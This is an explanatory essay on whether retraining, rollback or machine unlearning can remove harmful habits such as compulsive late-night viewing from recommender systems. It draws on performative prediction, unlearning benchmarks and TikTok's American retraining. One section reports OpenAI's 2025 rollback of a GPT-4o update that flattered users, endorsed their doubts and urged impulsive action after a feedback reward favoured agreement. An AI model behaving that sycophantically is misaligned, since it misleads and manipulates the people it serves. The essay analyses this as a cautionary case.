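Engineers often update a model by adjusting its existing weights, which saves time but can preserve traces of old data through many updates. Training from scratch starts from random weights, so the new model keeps no learned patterns that the current data do not support. For this reason, researchers use it as the standard for judging machine unlearning. It is the most expensive option for a large model, and it may be wasted effort, because a new model trained on the same logs with the same objective will probably learn much the same habit.

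Rollback, or restoring an older set of weights, is the fastest remedy, and the company already knows how the older version behaves. It works best when a particular update introduced the habit. However, the company loses every improvement made since, and the old model has not been trained on recently posted videos. Engineers therefore have to resume training it soon, using logs from people who have been using the newer version in the meantime.

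Whichever option the engineers choose, the model they install will influence the data they train on next.

### When a model shapes its own training data

A bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such forecasts performative because acting on them changes the outcome. Recommendations are another of the paper's examples, since people watch more of whatever a system puts at the top of their feed.

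The theory uses three symbols. θ stands for the model's parameters, which include its weights. D(θ) is the distribution of data that people produce while model θ is running. The loss ℓ(Z; θ) measures how badly model θ predicts a record Z. Repeated retraining then follows this rule:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z is drawn from D(θₜ)

To retrain the model, the company runs the current version, collects the resulting data, finds the model that would have predicted those data best, and installs it. A model is at a stable point if retraining leaves it unchanged, because it is already the best predictor of the behaviour it brings about.

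Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point, from any starting point, if

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how much people's behaviour changes when the model changes, and β/γ limits how much the best-fitting model changes when the data change. The constant γ describes how sharply the loss rises on either side of its minimum, and β describes how quickly the slope of the loss can vary. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ, so the loop settles if εβ/γ is below one, which roughly means that users and the model don't react too strongly to each other.

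If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, a model predicts a number between 0 and 1, but the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half, and 1 whenever it is lower. With each retraining, the prediction switches between 1 and 0, and this continues forever. A feed might cycle in a similar way if it showed people a type of clip until they were sick of it, withdrew it until they missed it, and then started again.

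The proof also assumes a loss with a single minimum, which the neural networks in large recommenders generally don't have. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) adapts the framework by making the data depend on a network's predictions instead of its parameters. For a deployed feed, the theorem is better treated as a guide to what matters than as a guarantee.

### Why a stable point need not be a good one

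Convergence means only that the model predicts its own consequences well. Perdomo and colleagues compare such a stable model with the performative optimum, the model with the lowest loss once its own influence on the data is counted. The optimum never has a higher loss than a stable model, as *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) notes, but it can still be worse for users.

The paper's coin-flipping example, adapted here to viewers and given invented numbers, shows how. Half of an app's viewers lean towards a certain kind of clip and half lean away from it. Without any influence from the model, the first group would watch such a clip 70 percent of the time, and they become 2 points more likely to watch for every 10 points the model's forecast is above 50 percent. The second group would watch 30 percent of the time, and they become 2 points less likely to watch for every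 10 points the forecast is below 50 percent.

| Model | Forecast for the first group | Actual rate of watching | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable point | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Performative optimum | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

At the stable point, the forecast is exactly right. The optimum overestimates by almost 7 points but has a lower error, because its forecasts push people towards more uniform behaviour, which is easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues studied a similar hidden incentive, in which a system scores better by changing the people it predicts.

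A stable point may not have the lowest possible loss, although Perdomo and colleagues prove that it comes close under similar conditions if people respond only weakly to the model. More importantly, a stable point with low loss may still be bad for users, because the loss measures errors in prediction and not users' regret. A feed can be stable when it correctly predicts that people will stay up until three in the morning and keeps them up by acting on that prediction.

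The framework also assumes that a model produces the same data whenever the company runs it, so restoring last year's model would also restore last year's behaviour. Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X gives some reason to doubt this. The accounts people had followed under the algorithmic feed continued to affect what they saw after they stopped using that feed, so a restored model may behave differently because its users have changed.

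### A feed that returns to its old mix

An invented example shows what a reset can and cannot achieve. Suppose late-night clips make up a share x of a feed, and each round of retraining changes that share to 0.2 + 0.6x. The 0.2 is the share of late-night clips the system would choose even if it had shown none in the previous round. The 0.6 is the strength of the feedback loop, the fraction of the current share that carries over through the logs.

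The table follows the feed from two starting points, and then shows what happens if engineers also reduce the 0.2 to 0.1.

| Round | Starting at 0.9 | Wiped to zero | Starting at 0.9, with 0.2 cut to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.000 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.740 | 0.200 | 0.640 |
| 2 | 0.644 | 0.320 | 0.484 |
| 3 | 0.586 | 0.392 | 0.390 |
| 4 | 0.552 | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| 5 | 0.531 | 0.461 | 0.301 |
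| Eventually | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The first two feeds end up with the same share. Resetting the share to zero works at first, but by the third round it has climbed more than three quarters of the way back to the level where it settles. Someone who tested the feed after one round would report success, but after five rounds they would see little sign that the company had changed anything.

The resting point is the share that the rule leaves unchanged, which is 0.2/(1 − 0.6) = 0.5. It does not depend on the starting share, so only a change to the 0.2 or the 0.6 can move it. Cutting the 0.2 to 0.1 lowers the resting point to 0.25, while cutting the 0.6 to 0.4 instead lowers it to a third.

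In a real system, a company could reduce the first number by giving late-night viewing less weight in the objective. It could reduce the second by reserving part of the feed for randomly chosen items, so that the next log depends less on the last ranking. Both are forms of redesign. Leaving some late-night views out of every future training run would also work. Engineers might call that retraining, but it is redesign too, because it permanently changes which signals the system may use, whereas a one-off filter changes only the starting point.

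If part of the 0.2 comes from a mistake, such as an inflated estimate of how many people want these clips, fresh and more accurate data will reduce it and move the resting point.

A one-off reset can also last if the feedback loop has more than one stable state. Suppose viewers mostly ignore late-night clips until these fill 40 percent of the feed, and then begin to binge. If the clips' share is below 40 percent, the next share is 10 percent; otherwise it is 70 percent. A feed that starts at 90 percent settles at 70 percent, but one reset to zero settles at 10 percent. The condition of Perdomo and colleagues excludes this case, because near the threshold a tiny change in the feed causes a large change in behaviour. Real viewers may not meet that condition, so experiments are needed to find out whether a reset will last.

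### The sleep campaign as accidental retraining

The Chinese sleep-reminder campaign, which raised late-night use by 14.75 percent and total use by 2.18 percent, comes closest to such an experiment. It briefly changed what some people saw without changing the objective or the interface, and the rest of the effect came from the platform's routine updates.

The campaign ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022. Luo and colleagues analysed 200,000 people who had used the app on the first day, half from the tenth of users whose feeds could receive the boosted reminders and half from the rest. They compared the two groups in full, whether or not each person had seen a reminder. This preserves the benefit of random assignment, because only people who are still awake see a reminder.

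The boost raised a reminder's score but didn't guarantee it a place in the feed, and only 18.5 percent of the treated users received a reminder, against 2.3 percent of the comparison group. The increases in use are averages over all the treated users, so the effect on the people the boost reached must have been several times larger. The researchers estimate that these people's total use rose by 13.5 percent and their late-night use by 93 percent.

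The baseline for the second figure is late-night use across all users, including the roughly one third of the sample who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. during the campaign. People who were up at that hour presumably had a higher baseline, so the result does not mean that one short video nearly doubled their usual night-time viewing. Still, the effect is surprisingly large for a single clip of under thirty seconds.

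The boost could not have reached people who never opened the app at night, and their use was the same in both groups. If the treated group had contained keener users from the start, there would probably have been a difference among these people too.

The gain in total use fell to between 0.8 and 1 percent in the six weeks after the campaign, and then became too small to detect. The late-night gain lasted longer, staying between 3.6 and 6.9 percent over the following eight weeks.

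### Did the recommender learn?

The strongest evidence that it did is that the treated users' feeds still differed after the boost ended. Over the next eight weeks, games' share of recommendations was, in relative terms, 3.9 percent higher than in the comparison group. Astrology gained 3 percent and anime 2.5 percent, while books lost 2.4 percent and cars 1.8 percent. The shifts were small, with games going from about 3.9 percent of the feed to 4.1 percent, but users were assigned at random, so the shifts are hard to attribute to anything except the campaign.

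Another possible explanation is that users' tastes changed and the recommender responded. Celebrity videos might, for instance, have acted as advertisements and made people want similar entertainment. Luo and colleagues tested this by measuring what the system recommended separately from how often people played what it recommended. Recommendations rose most in the categories that had tended to appear alongside celebrity videos before the campaign. The play rate rose in almost every category, with no clear relation to celebrities. If the videos had acted as advertisements, the play rate should have risen most in the related categories, so the pattern suggests that the recommender changed. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule out a general increase in people's attachment to the app, although viewing of live streams, which were not part of the campaign, did not rise.

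Their other test is weaker. If the system had learned about neglected tastes, its recommendations should have changed most for users whose tastes it was unsure of. The researchers divided users into fifths by how many celebrity videos they had been receiving. The share of such videos rose by 1.1 percent in the second fifth and 1.7 percent in the third, and hardly changed among users who already received the most. This is the expected pattern, but the differences between the groups are only about one and a half times their standard errors, so they could easily be due to chance.

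The explanation does not fit well with the small gain in celebrity entertainment, which rose only 0.6 percent in the weeks after the campaign, far less than games. A system that had detected an unmet demand for celebrities would presumably have recommended more celebrity entertainment. Time of day may explain some of the shift, because the platform's ranking takes it into account and people who stayed up later may have received more of whatever it usually shows at that hour. This would not explain why they stayed up later.

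As a test of resets, the experiment had mixed results. The extra use faded, as it would in a feed with one resting point. But the new mix of content mostly persisted, and the shift towards games was as large on average over the following eight weeks as during the campaign. A small push can apparently alter a feed for at least two months. This is encouraging for engineers who want to improve a feed, but it also means that temporary changes may not be harmless.

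### Better matching, or a stronger pull?

None of this shows that the campaign taught the recommender a harmful habit. Luo and colleagues think the campaign improved the match between users and videos. They call it forced exploration because it made the system try something it would otherwise have neglected and learn from the result. The higher play rate supports their view, since people skipped less of what they saw.

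But people would also skip less if the feed had become more moreish, in Kleinberg and colleagues' sense. The timing gives some reason to suspect this, because the increase was concentrated in the hours when the platform was urging people to sleep. It isn't proof, since shift workers and insomniacs may be glad to have something good to watch at those hours.

Under the two readings, people would make different choices in advance. The platform could have tested this by offering both groups a tool for limiting their own late-night use, like the one in Allcott and colleagues' experiment. If the treated users had set stricter limits than the other group, that would suggest a stronger pull and not only a better match. Luo and colleagues did not measure this.

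The experiment matters for retraining under either reading. Engineers who add break reminders or calming videos to a feed are also adding to its training data. If people watch a charming actor tell them to go to bed, the system may record only that they watched. Engineers could keep reactions to such material out of the logs. They would also need to follow both groups for weeks after the campaign, because a test that stopped on the last day would miss the system's later behavior. Even a long test may understate the change, since the model uses many of the same weights for all users, and what it learns from the treated group can affect everyone else's feed.

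### TikTok's retraining on American data

In January 2026, a new joint venture took over TikTok's American operations. The venture will "retrain, test, and update" TikTok's recommender using data from American users, according to *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, a press release from Silver Lake, one of the investors. Fortune (2026) reported that the venture would use only American data.

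The aim of the retraining was national security. In 2024, Congress passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the American business or face a ban. Supporters feared that the Chinese government could use the app to spread propaganda or collect Americans' data. The press release lists the retraining under "Algorithm Security", next to plans for secure storage and code review, and does not mention compulsive use.

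Retraining on American data could plausibly weaken a bias that came from elsewhere, such as a tendency to bury certain political subjects. There is less reason to expect it to reduce compulsive use. American viewers also lose sleep to short videos, and their logs record how they reacted to the feed ByteDance's system gave them. If the objective still rewards watching, a model trained on those logs will probably learn to keep them watching. In the invented feed above, the new data might change the starting share, but it would move the resting point only if Americans respond differently from other users.

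It is also unclear what the venture has retrained. In late May, the Democratic senator Edward Markey complained in a letter to the company that it had published no timeline or progress report after four months (Markey, 2026). He asked whether the retraining would cover the whole core system or only parts of it, and whether the data would include people's behaviour or only details from their profiles. The answers would matter just as much to someone worried about compulsive use. Adjusting ByteDance's existing weights with American data could preserve much of what they had already learned, while training from scratch would not.

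ByteDance still owns the algorithm and licenses it to the venture, in which it holds a 19.9 percent stake. *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026), a court filing by a former employee and two investors in TikTok's competitors, alleges that the American and global businesses continue to share machine-learning models. If that is true, habits learned from users abroad could still reach American feeds. But the allegation comes from one side in a lawsuit, and the filing is about Chinese influence.

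Even the government's account is inconsistent about whether the retraining is finished. *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), a July opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, concluded that federal employees could use TikTok on their work phones, partly because the venture "has revised" the algorithm. Its evidence was a letter dated 6 March, in which the venture's general counsel wrote that the company was "retraining, testing, and updating" the algorithm. The opinion cites no independent test.

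Nobody appears to have published a study of compulsive use on the American app before and after the change. The nearest work concerns censorship. After users complained that TikTok was suppressing some subjects, CSMaP, a New York University research centre on social media and politics, tracked posts containing certain keywords. WBHM's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* names Benjamin Guinaudeau of Université Laval and seven co-authors, who found that posts on both political and non-political subjects had collapsed at about the same time. This fits TikTok's explanation of a broad outage on 25 January.

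The researchers could not rule out a change to the recommender itself. In Good Authority, a political science publication, they wrote that TikTok releases too little data for a more detailed analysis. A study of compulsive use would also be limited by the lack of data, and by the outage, which came within days of the change in ownership. Outsiders also don't know when the retraining took place, so they can't separate use before it from use after it. A fall in average screen time could be due to the outage, to users who left in protest, or to a worse feed, and none of these would mean that the remaining users had gained more control over their time.

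### Rolling back GPT-4o

The best-documented rollback of a model that had learned to please people too much involves the chatbot ChatGPT. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts, encourage their anger and urge them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the new signal probably favoured agreement. OpenAI thinks this signal and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the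 main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI's tests missed the model's sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its launch process and relied on the evaluation and A/B results instead. A feed company that judges each new version by engagement can make the same mistake.

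OpenAI completed the launch on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The rollback was easier than it would be for a feed, for several reasons. The fault had arrived with one update, and an acceptable earlier version was only a few days old. That version had also been trained without the extra reward signal, so restoring it reversed the change to the objective as well as the change to the weights. OpenAI also had a written standard to judge the model by, since its specification for its models had a section against sycophancy, as the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out to Fortune (2025). Recommender companies rarely publish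 a comparable standard for how long their users should stay.

The rollback stopped the immediate problem, but another update trained on the same mix of rewards might have brought it back. OpenAI therefore announced further changes to how it notices bad habits. It said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and block launches over faults in a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before its release.

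OpenAI also planned a separate change to address the cause. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would revise its use of feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This changes the objective, so it is a form of redesign. It may help, depending on how OpenAI measures satisfaction. If the company uses return visits as the measure, it will have the same weakness as Pinterest's long-term rewards. Both of OpenAI's posts describe intentions, so they are better evidence of what the company thought had gone wrong than of whether the changes worked.

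A short-video company that wanted to copy this rollback would first have to find a version from before the habit. If the habit built up over hundreds of launches that each added a fraction of a percent to viewing time, that version may be years old. Its training data would include none of today's videos and few of today's users. If the company kept its current objective, the first round of retraining would also start to bring the habit back.

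## Machine unlearning: removing the influence of chosen data

Machine unlearning is meant to remove only the influence of chosen training data. Restoring an old version of a recommender, by contrast, discards everything the system has learned since then, good and bad.

Machine unlearning comes from privacy law. Experts have proposed it since about 2016 as a way to honour the "right to be forgotten" in the EU's data protection law (GDPR), according to *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024). Many researchers think this right covers models trained on a person's data as well as the data itself, although lawyers still dispute this. Scrapping a whole model because one user has left would be extreme, and retraining it after every request would be expensive.

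Engineers could also use machine unlearning to remove a harmful habit, by finding the data the algorithm learned it from and removing their influence. This works only if the habit depends on data that someone can identify, and if the algorithm's objective does not lead it to relearn the habit from the remaining data.

### What counts as unlearning

*ERASE* (Lubitzsch, de Rijke and Schelter, 2026), a benchmark for unlearning in recommender systems, gives the standard definitions. D is the full training data. The forget set, D_f, contains the records to remove, and the retain set, D_r, contains the rest. A is the training algorithm, so A(D) is the original model and A(D_r) is the model that retraining from scratch without the forget set would produce. U is the unlearning algorithm, which starts from the original model.

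Training involves chance, for instance in the starting weights, so two runs on the same data produce slightly different models. The definition therefore compares probabilities. Unlearning is exact if, for every set T of possible models,

P(A(D_r) ∈ T) = P(U(A(D), D_r, D_f) ∈ T)

T could be the set of models that recommend whisky to a user called Anna. If unlearning is exact, Anna is just as likely to get whisky recommendations after unlearning as after retraining, and the same holds for anything else a model might do.

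Approximate unlearning allows a limited difference:

P(A(D_r) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε × P(U(A(D), D_r, D_f) ∈ T) + δ

The same must hold with the two probabilities swapped. ε limits the ratio between them, and δ adds a small fixed allowance. Suppose ε is 0.1, δ is 0.01, and a retrained model would have a 20 percent chance of recommending whisky to Anna. After unlearning, the chance must be between about 17 and 23 percent. If ε and δ are both zero, unlearning is exact.

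Both definitions measure how close the unlearned model is to a retrained one, and neither requires the retrained model to be free of the habit. If a model retrained without Anna's purchases had a 90 percent chance of recommending whisky to her, perfect unlearning would leave that chance at 90 percent.

### Retraining one shard at a time

One way to achieve exact unlearning is to arrange the original training so that each record affects only a small part of the system. SISA, a general method from 2021, does this in four steps:

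1. Divide the training data into parts, called shards.
2. Train a separate model on each shard.
3. Combine the models' predictions.
4. When someone asks for a deletion, retrain only the model whose shard held the record.

RecEraser adapted SISA to recommenders in 2022. It divides the data more carefully, keeping the shards balanced, and learns how much weight to give each model's predictions.

With ten equal shards, one deletion takes about a tenth of the computation of a full retraining. But deletion requests come from users all over the data, as Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Fast Unrank in Collaborative Filtering Recommendation*. Ten requests that fall at random among ten shards affect six or seven of them on average, and thirty requests affect nearly all of them.

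*Obliviate* (Prakash, Singh and colleagues, 2026) raises a problem specific to recommenders, which rely largely on the pattern that people with similar histories like similar things. If two similar users are in different shards, no model is trained on both users' data, and the recommendations get worse.

### Estimating how the weights would have changed

Influence-function methods keep the data together and estimate where retraining would have moved the weights. Prakash and colleagues derive the basic formula. Training stops at a minimum of the loss, where its slope is zero. Let g be the forget set's contribution to the slope at that point. The retain set's contribution must cancel it, so it is −g. Without the forget set, the weights are therefore no longer at a minimum. If H is the curvature of the loss, a single correction, known as a Newton step, takes the weights close to the new minimum:

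θ_new ≈ θ_old + H⁻¹g

(The paper's statement of this result has a minus sign, but its proof leads to a plus.)

Suppose a model has a single weight, which predicts how many minutes someone will watch. Its training data are four sessions of 2 minutes and one of 12 minutes, in which the viewer fell asleep. If the loss is half the squared error, the best prediction is the average, 4 minutes. For the long session, g is 4 − 12 = −8 and H is 5, so the formula for unlearning it gives 4 − 8/5 = 2.4 minutes. Retraining on the other four sessions would give 2. The estimate is slightly too high because H still includes the deleted session. With 99 short sessions instead of four, the formula gives 2.001, so the method works best when the forget set is a tiny part of the data.

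H has a row and a column for every weight, so a model with a million weights would need a table of a trillion numbers. SCIF, an influence method for recommenders, avoids this by updating only selected weights, such as those representing the users concerned. It also includes some retained records in the calculation so that the model does not lose useful knowledge along with the deleted data.

The formula assumes that the loss is roughly bowl-shaped near the trained weights. Where it isn't, the correction can be far too large. *Towards a Real-World Aligned Benchmark for Unlearning in Recommender Systems* (Lubitzsch, Ovcharenko and colleagues, 2025), a pilot for ERASE, reports this problem with grocery orders from the delivery company Instacart. The researchers simulated about 1,000 shoppers who withdrew their alcohol purchases one after another. SCIF's corrections averaged about 1 in size,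 but a few exceeded 100, and each bad correction harmed all the later ones. At the end, 28 percent of the shoppers still had alcohol among their top 20 recommendations. Capping the size of each correction at 1 reduced this to 0.44 percent.

### Resetting or disturbing the weights

Other methods deliberately damage the model and then repair it by fine-tuning, or training it a little more, on the retained data. ERASE includes three of these methods that did well in a 2023 competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

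Kookmin resets a small fraction of the model's weights to their untrained state. It chooses them by comparing how the forget set and a sample of retained data would each change the model. Seif adds random noise to the weights. Fanchuan first trains the model to assign equal probability to all options for each forgotten record. It then alternates between ordinary fine-tuning and separating forgotten records from retained ones.

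These methods have no ε-δ guarantee, and their results depend heavily on their settings. Kookmin's designers got their best results by resetting 30 percent of the weights, but they handled a single large request followed by a long repair. In ERASE, where many small requests arrive in sequence, resetting that many ruined the model after a few requests, so ERASE used 0.01 percent instead. Seif has a similar problem, because each request adds more noise than the short repair can undo.

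### The ERASE benchmark

The best-known earlier benchmark, *CURE4Rec* (2024), mainly tests the removal of whole users. It deletes up to 5 percent of the data at once, which is unrealistic for a large company. The pilot for ERASE gives the example of Bol, a European online shop with 13 million users, where 650,000 people would have to ask for their data to be deleted on the same day.

In ERASE, Lubitzsch and colleagues tested seven unlearning algorithms on nine recommender models and nine datasets of shopping baskets, browsing and listening sessions, and ratings. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds and used more than 13,000 hours of GPU time. The algorithms had to handle sequential unlearning requests in two scenarios.

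In the first, spammers had added fake activity amounting to 1 percent of the training data. On browsing data from an online shop, the spam had reduced the best model's ranking quality from 42.3 to 41.4 percent, and the best unlearning algorithm, SCIF, restored it to 42.3, the same as retraining. Ranking quality is measured by nDCG@20, a standard score that is higher when the items people later chose appear near the top of a list of 20. Kookmin and Seif did much worse, and Seif removed almost all of the model's ranking quality.

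In the second scenario, individual users withdrew their interactions with a sensitive category. Lubitzsch and colleagues give the examples of meat for a new vegetarian and alcohol for someone with an addiction. They measured the result with Sensitive@k, the percentage of these users who still have at least one sensitive item among their top k recommendations.

Suppose five people withdraw their alcohol purchases from the training data. After unlearning, Ben's top 20 recommendations still include one beer, in 19th place, Carla's include six wines, and the other three people's contain no alcohol. Two of the five people still have alcohol in their top 20, so Sensitive@20 is 40 percent. If retraining would have left only one of the five with alcohol, the unlearning method did 20 points worse. The measure counts Ben and Carla equally. It also ignores the quality of the other recommendations, so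 a broken model that recommends items almost at random can score well.

On MovieLens, a set of film ratings, all four algorithms that could run on the best model came within about 1.5 points of retraining. The test was easy because retraining left only 0.06 percent of users with a sensitive film. Seif left no users with one, but only because it ruined the rankings, whose quality fell from 9.5 to 0.2 percent.

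The results on Instacart were much worse. With six of the seven algorithms, the share of users with sensitive items was 23 to 52 points higher than with retraining, and the seventh failed to produce a usable model. Seif had the smallest gap, but it had again wrecked the model. The gaps for the other five were 37 to 52 points.

The model matters too. With another model on the same orders, Kookmin left 35 percent of users with sensitive items, against 63 percent after retraining. In the pilot, which used that same model, Kookmin left only 0.06 percent with alcohol. ERASE doesn't specify which category it removed from each dataset, so it is hard to tell how much of this difference is due to the category of goods.

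Speed is the other obstacle. Senior staff at European companies told Lubitzsch and colleagues that deletion requests take effect only at the next weekly or monthly retraining, which can last up to a day. To handle a request within minutes, an algorithm has to be about a thousand times faster than retraining. The researchers consider an algorithm ready for deployment if it is that fast and comes within about 1 percent of retraining's effectiveness. Most of the algorithms missed at least one of these targets. On Instacart, SCIF took about a second per request, compared with a day for retraining, but left 82 percent of users with sensitive items. On a large set of songs from social media, it took one to four hours.

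### Habits that survive retraining

The results for the retrained models are more informative than those for the unlearning algorithms. The table below gives ERASE's results for the best model on each dataset. The last column shows SCIF's ranking quality as a percentage of the retrained model's.

| Dataset | Users with sensitive items after retraining | After SCIF | Ranking quality after SCIF |
|---|---|---|---|
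| Dunnhumby (shopping) | 0% | 0% | 45% |
| MovieLens (films) | 0.1% | 1% | 91% |
| 30music (songs) | 3% | 12% | 98% |
| Instacart (groceries) | 37% | 82% | 94% |
| Food (Amazon reviews) | 50% | 46% | 168% |
| Books (Amazon reviews) | 78% | 83% | 5% |

(Lubitzsch and colleagues suggest that unlearned models can beat retrained ones because retraining ran out of time. This is less convincing for Food, where it finished in about four hours and the limit was a day.)

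Retraining from scratch removes all influence of the withdrawn records. Yet on Books, nearly four in five of the users who made a request still had sensitive items in their top 20 after retraining. The model must have learned to recommend these from other data, such as the person's remaining purchases or the purchases of people like them. A better unlearning algorithm would not help, because the goal of unlearning is to match the retrained model.

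These figures do not show how much retraining helped, since ERASE's tables omit the exposure before each request. Lubitzsch, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Neighborhood-Aware Unlearning for Generative Recommendation*, for Amazon shoppers who withdrew their interactions with an unwanted category. On sports products, retraining reduced the share of these shoppers with an unwanted item in their top 10 recommendations from 49.8 to 29.3 percent. On beauty products, where the unwanted category was hair-loss treatments, the share rose from 14.9 to 16.2 percent. Only 12 to 14 people made requests in each run, so the small rise means little, but there is no sign that retraining reduced recommendations of hair-loss treatments.

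A social media feed would have the same difficulty. Suppose someone recovering from a gambling problem deletes every casino video from their history. They still watch football and poker, and often use the feed at two in the morning, like thousands of other users who do watch casino videos. A model trained on those users' data may well recommend casino videos to them again.

In *LEGO*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about personal traits. A recommender can infer a user's age, gender or race from their behaviour even if nobody entered it. Since the trait was never a record in the training data, there is nothing to put in the forget set, and even retraining from scratch doesn't remove it. Their method adjusts the numbers that represent each user so that these contain as little information as possible about the trait while staying close to their original values. Engineers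 could perhaps use this to hide a tendency to binge when tired. They would already need to know about the tendency in some users, and the recommender could infer it again the next time it was trained.

The benchmarks cannot test whether a recommender will relearn a habit from its objective, because they use fixed records of past behaviour and nobody sees or reacts to the new recommendations. In a live feed people do react, and if the objective still rewards late-night viewing, the habit can return, as it did after the wipe in the invented feed described earlier. And when a habit reflects what millions of people do, the data responsible for it make up most of the log.

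Unlearning is most useful when the misleading data are separate from the rest and will not recur. Examples include spam from known fake accounts and the activity recorded during the week when a user's younger brother borrowed the phone.

### Methods that suppress more than retraining would

Several newer methods produce fewer unwanted recommendations than a retrained model, because they do more than imitate one.

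Obliviate, from Sony Research India, has two stages. The first takes a Newton step like the one above, but replaces H with an easily computed estimate based on statistics the training software already keeps. It stores the correction in a small add-on called a low-rank adapter, without changing the original weights. The second stage trains the adapter to rank each deleted item below items the person never chose, while keeping predictions about a sample of retained records close to the originals. Prakash and colleagues report that the method works even when deleting 20 percent of the data, with ranking quality up to 9 percent better than competing methods. It is up to three times as fast as strong methods that rely on partial retraining.

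Retraining a model without a record removes that record's evidence about whether the person likes the item. Obliviate's second stage instead treats the deleted item as something the person dislikes. This may suit someone who is avoiding alcohol, but not someone who deletes a film from their history for privacy and would still enjoy similar ones.

Zhao and colleagues are more explicit about this change of aim. They call their approach "unranking" and try to push deleted items so far down the list that users are unlikely to reach them. They report that unranking is 50 times faster than earlier methods.

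Generative recommenders need a different approach. They predict the next item's code one token at a time, much as a language model produces words, and similar items have codes that begin with the same tokens. For example, two hair-loss shampoos might have the codes 12-7-3 and 12-7-9. An item's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so if unlearning the first shampoo halves the probability of token 12, it also halves the probability of the second shampoo.

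Lubitzsch, Tang and colleagues found that this spillover is easy to miss. After they removed spam from the beauty data with a standard method, the model had 97 percent of the retrained model's ranking quality overall, but only 87 percent for items that shared the promoted item's first token. Their method adds a term that raises or lowers the probability of similar items. Raising that probability protected legitimate items similar to the promoted one and increased their ranking quality from 87 to 108 percent of the retrained model's.

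Lowering it suits people who want to avoid a whole category. For sports products, this reduced the share of requesting users who were recommended an unwanted item from 49.8 to 11.1 percent, compared with 29.3 percent after retraining. However, ranking quality fell to 92.4 percent of the retrained model's. The added term also cut exposure to these products among users who had made no request, from 1.4 to 0.5 percent.

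The improvement would be lost if the company retrained a week later on the same retained data, because this would produce the retrained model and raise exposure back to about 29 percent. To keep exposure at 11 percent, engineers would have to repeat the suppression after every retraining or redesign the system by building the suppression into its objective.

Concept unlearning is even closer to removing a habit, because it targets an idea instead of a list of records. TRACER, a 2026 method for generative recommenders, gives new codes to all the items associated with a concept. It did poorly when Lubitzsch, Tang and colleagues tried it on spam, a task it wasn't designed for. On two of their three datasets, it left the promoted item's exposure further from the retrained model's than doing nothing did. The evaluation of *CURE* (2026), a method for recommenders built on language models, still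 measures how closely predictions about the deleted data match a retrained model's, so a model could pass while keeping a habit that survives retraining.

When a category is clearly labeled, filtering it out is simpler than unlearning. A filter that removes alcohol from Anna's list would bring her exposure to zero at once, whatever the model has learned. But many of the habits that lead to compulsive use have no such label. For example, which videos keep Anna up later than she wants depends on Anna and the time of night.

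### When only some of the responsible data can be found

In the cases described so far, the engineers knew exactly which records to remove. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) studies the more realistic case in which engineers have found only some of the bad data. In privacy cases, the person making the request specifies the records, but a company that discovers a fault in its model has to look for the data that caused it and will probably miss some.

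Goel and colleagues tested this with image classifiers. In one experiment, they added a tiny white mark to some training images and gave them all the same wrong label, so the model learned to apply that label to any image with the mark. In another, they swapped the labels of some images between two classes, such as cats and dogs. They then gave the unlearning algorithms a random portion of the altered images, from 10 to 100 percent, to unlearn.

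Retraining without the identified images worked poorly unless they included nearly all the altered ones. When the researchers had altered 1 percent of the training data, finding 80 percent of the altered images was not enough, because the model still learned the same mistake from the rest. In a training set of 50,000 images, the rest would be only 100 images. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) also accepts that a retrained model is not the right standard when some bad data remain in the set kept for retraining.

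One algorithm, Selective Synaptic Dampening, did better. It shrinks the weights that are unusually important for the identified examples. Given only 10 percent of the marked images, it removed the false association, although the model's overall accuracy fell noticeably. It failed completely on the swapped labels.

A compulsive viewing habit is probably more like the swapped labels than the white mark. The mark appears only in bad examples, so the model may store the mistake in a few weights that it uses for little else. A session that someone regrets can have the same videos and viewing times as one they enjoyed, and the model uses the same weights to predict both. This is only an analogy, since Goel and colleagues did not study recommenders.

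The experiments by Goel and colleagues also assume that the identified examples are a random sample of the bad ones. A company that relied on complaints would not have a random sample, because people who report a regretted session probably differ from those who don't. It could instead ask a random sample of users which sessions they regretted, train a classifier to find similar sessions, and remove those as well. Goel and colleagues expect this kind of approach to work when the bad data are easy to recognise, but to fail when there are few known examples and the differences are subtle. Continuing to use the classifier to filter all future training data would be redesign.

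### The gap between unlearning and policy aims

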